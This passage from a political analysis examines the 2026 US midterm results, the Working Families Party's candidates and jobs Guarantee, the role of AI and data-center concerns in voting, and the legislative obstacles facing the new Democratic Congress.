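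Before any results were known, Mitchell's memo named seven candidates to watch, which made the party's claims easier to check. All four in closely divided places won, if Villegas's lead held. Of the three in more Republican places, Poindexter won and Nixon lost. Ackerman reported that the third, Justin J. Pearson of Tennessee, was running 20 points ahead of Harris's share of the vote, compared with about 8 points for House Democrats nationally. This strong record supports the party's judgment about candidates more than its judgment about policy, since only two of the seven had signed the Guarantee by May.

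Centrists can draw a different lesson from the same election. Democrats who are not on the party's list won statewide in Kansas, Texas and South Carolina, all of which Trump had carried by at least 13 points. The party's new House members won five of the roughly 45 seats Democrats gained. David Mirtz, a co-chair of the party in New York City, accepts part of this argument. In The Chief's *The Working Families Party and the midterms* (2026), he writes that moderates won by large margins and took reliably Republican districts, including in the South, and he credits the victory to both wings of the Democratic Party.

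But the results also weaken the centrist warning that voters would reject left-wing nominees in competitive seats, since Michigan voters elected two of them. A swing this large can hide a candidate's weaknesses, though. If El-Sayed ran two points behind other Democrats because of his politics, the gap didn't change the outcome in 2026, but it could lose Democrats a seat in a closer year.

In New York, more than 370,000 people voted for Governor Kathy Hochul on the party's ballot line, enough to make the party the third largest in the state. Hochul won by 20 points and didn't need those votes, but they will help the party bargain in Albany. Many of the party's activists dislike Hochul, so votes for her are weak evidence of support for a national jobs program.

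### How much AI mattered

In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis in the AI newsletter Transformer, Hashim (2026) writes that AI does not seem to have decided many votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech*, however, attributes the Democratic victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, a guide from the Higher Ground Institute, cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote.

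The exit poll and Hashim's judgment are compatible. A lifelong Democrat who is angry about a data center can honestly call it a major factor in their vote, even if they were always going to vote for the Democrat. AI had also ranked low in March, when Blue Rose Research made people choose between issues. The exit poll is good evidence that voters were thinking about AI, but it doesn't show how many votes AI changed.

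The ballot measures are better evidence because people were voting only on data centers. Gage counts 41 local measures in ten states, and the industry lost 40 of them. Such measures appear mostly where residents have already organized against a project, so the rest of the country might vote differently. Still, that is unlikely to fully explain such lopsided results, and they support the party's decision to recruit opponents of data centers. They are weaker evidence of what voters want done about AI job loss, because someone who votes against a data center over the electricity bill would not necessarily want the government to hire office workers.

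Among committees focused on AI, those that wanted more regulation spent $44.4 million on the midterms and the industry's allies spent $27.9 million, Gage reports. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear the industry's money less after the industry lost the one competitive race it entered. If that happens, they might find it easier to support a proposal like Representative Greg Casar's to tax AI companies.

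### What the new Congress could pass

The new Congress opens on 3 January 2027. Franzen (2026) reported in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that Democrats had taken at least seven Senate seats from Republicans by the morning after the election. That would give them at least 54 of the 100 seats if they lost none of their own. Hashim thought they might reach 56. Democrats will choose which bills come to a vote, but they may not be able to pass a jobs program into law.

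The first obstacle is the filibuster. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so Democrats would need four Republican votes if they have 56 seats and six if they have 54. A few Republicans, including Josh Hawley, have supported union-friendly bills, but they would find it much harder to accept a large public jobs program paid for by taxes on the rich.

Democrats could avoid the filibuster through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass tax and spending changes by a simple majority. Funding for jobs would fit the procedure well, as would a wealth tax or token tax to pay for them. Other parts of the plan would be at risk, because the rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. In 2021 the Senate's parliamentarian advised that a $15 minimum wage did not qualify. A wage floor for jobs the government itself funds would have a better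 chance, but a rule making it easier for the program's workers to unionize might not survive. A reconciliation bill also can't add to deficits beyond the years it covers, usually ten, so a permanent jobs program would need a permanent source of money.

The president is the bigger obstacle. Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump can still veto federal legislation. That includes reconciliation bills. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house, so if every member voted, Democrats would need about 30 Republicans in the House and at least 11 in the Senate. Without Trump's signature, a program on the scale the Working Families Party seems to want will have to wait for another president.

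Hashim is optimistic that Trump might sign a strong AI bill, because Republicans have just suffered a severe defeat and AI companies are softening their opposition to regulation. But the bill he has in mind would require safety tests and government approval for the most powerful AI systems. It might cost the government very little, while a jobs program would cost billions of dollars and expand the federal payroll. His list of possible new laws includes strict liability for AI developers and limits on data centers, but no help for displaced workers.

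Democratic leaders also have other priorities. The day after the election, they talked about lower prices, affordable health care and an end to the conflict in the Middle East, according to News From The States' *Following midterm landslide, Democrats pressed by supporters to deliver on promises* (2026). On AI, the demand is mostly for rules. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts representative and a sponsor of one of the main AI safety bills, argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that voters backed guardrails and that Democrats shouldn't wait until 2028 to deliver them.

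A jobs program has little place in labor's plans either. A week after the election, the AFL-CIO and the Congressional Labor Caucus presented their agenda outside the Capitol. Gruenberg reports that it includes easier organizing, a higher minimum wage, restored health insurance subsidies, an end to cuts in food aid and Medicaid, and human control of AI at work. Liz Shuler, the federation's president, said that "our tax dollars" should go to "good union jobs". That is close to the language of the Guarantee, but it could mean attaching union conditions to existing government spending. Mark Pocan, one of the caucus's leaders, signed the Guarantee in the spring.

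Shuler could change priorities if data center construction slows. Goldman Sachs warned investors after the election that short-term moratoriums could affect about 45 percent of the planned growth in American data center capacity, Hashim reports. Construction workers would then need other projects sooner than they expected. Their unions might become more interested in a jobs program, or might blame the party that campaigned for the pause.

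Bills that have not passed expire when the old Congress ends, so Casar, Ayanna Pressley, Chris Van Hollen and Cory Booker would have to reintroduce their proposals. At least some of them probably will, since Pressley and Booker have both reintroduced theirs before. With a Democratic majority, the sponsors can now hope for hearings, where they would have to answer questions about cost and eligibility that the Working Families Party has left open.

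Booker's pilot has the best chance of becoming law under Trump, though not a good one. Congress has to pass spending bills every year to keep the government open, and Franzen expects the majority to use negotiations over those bills against the administration. The pilot is a three-year trial in a few struggling places, which is small enough to include in a spending deal. Democrats could also use their Senate majority to reject Trump's nominees to the National Labor Relations Board, which will help decide whether workers in a future program can form unions.
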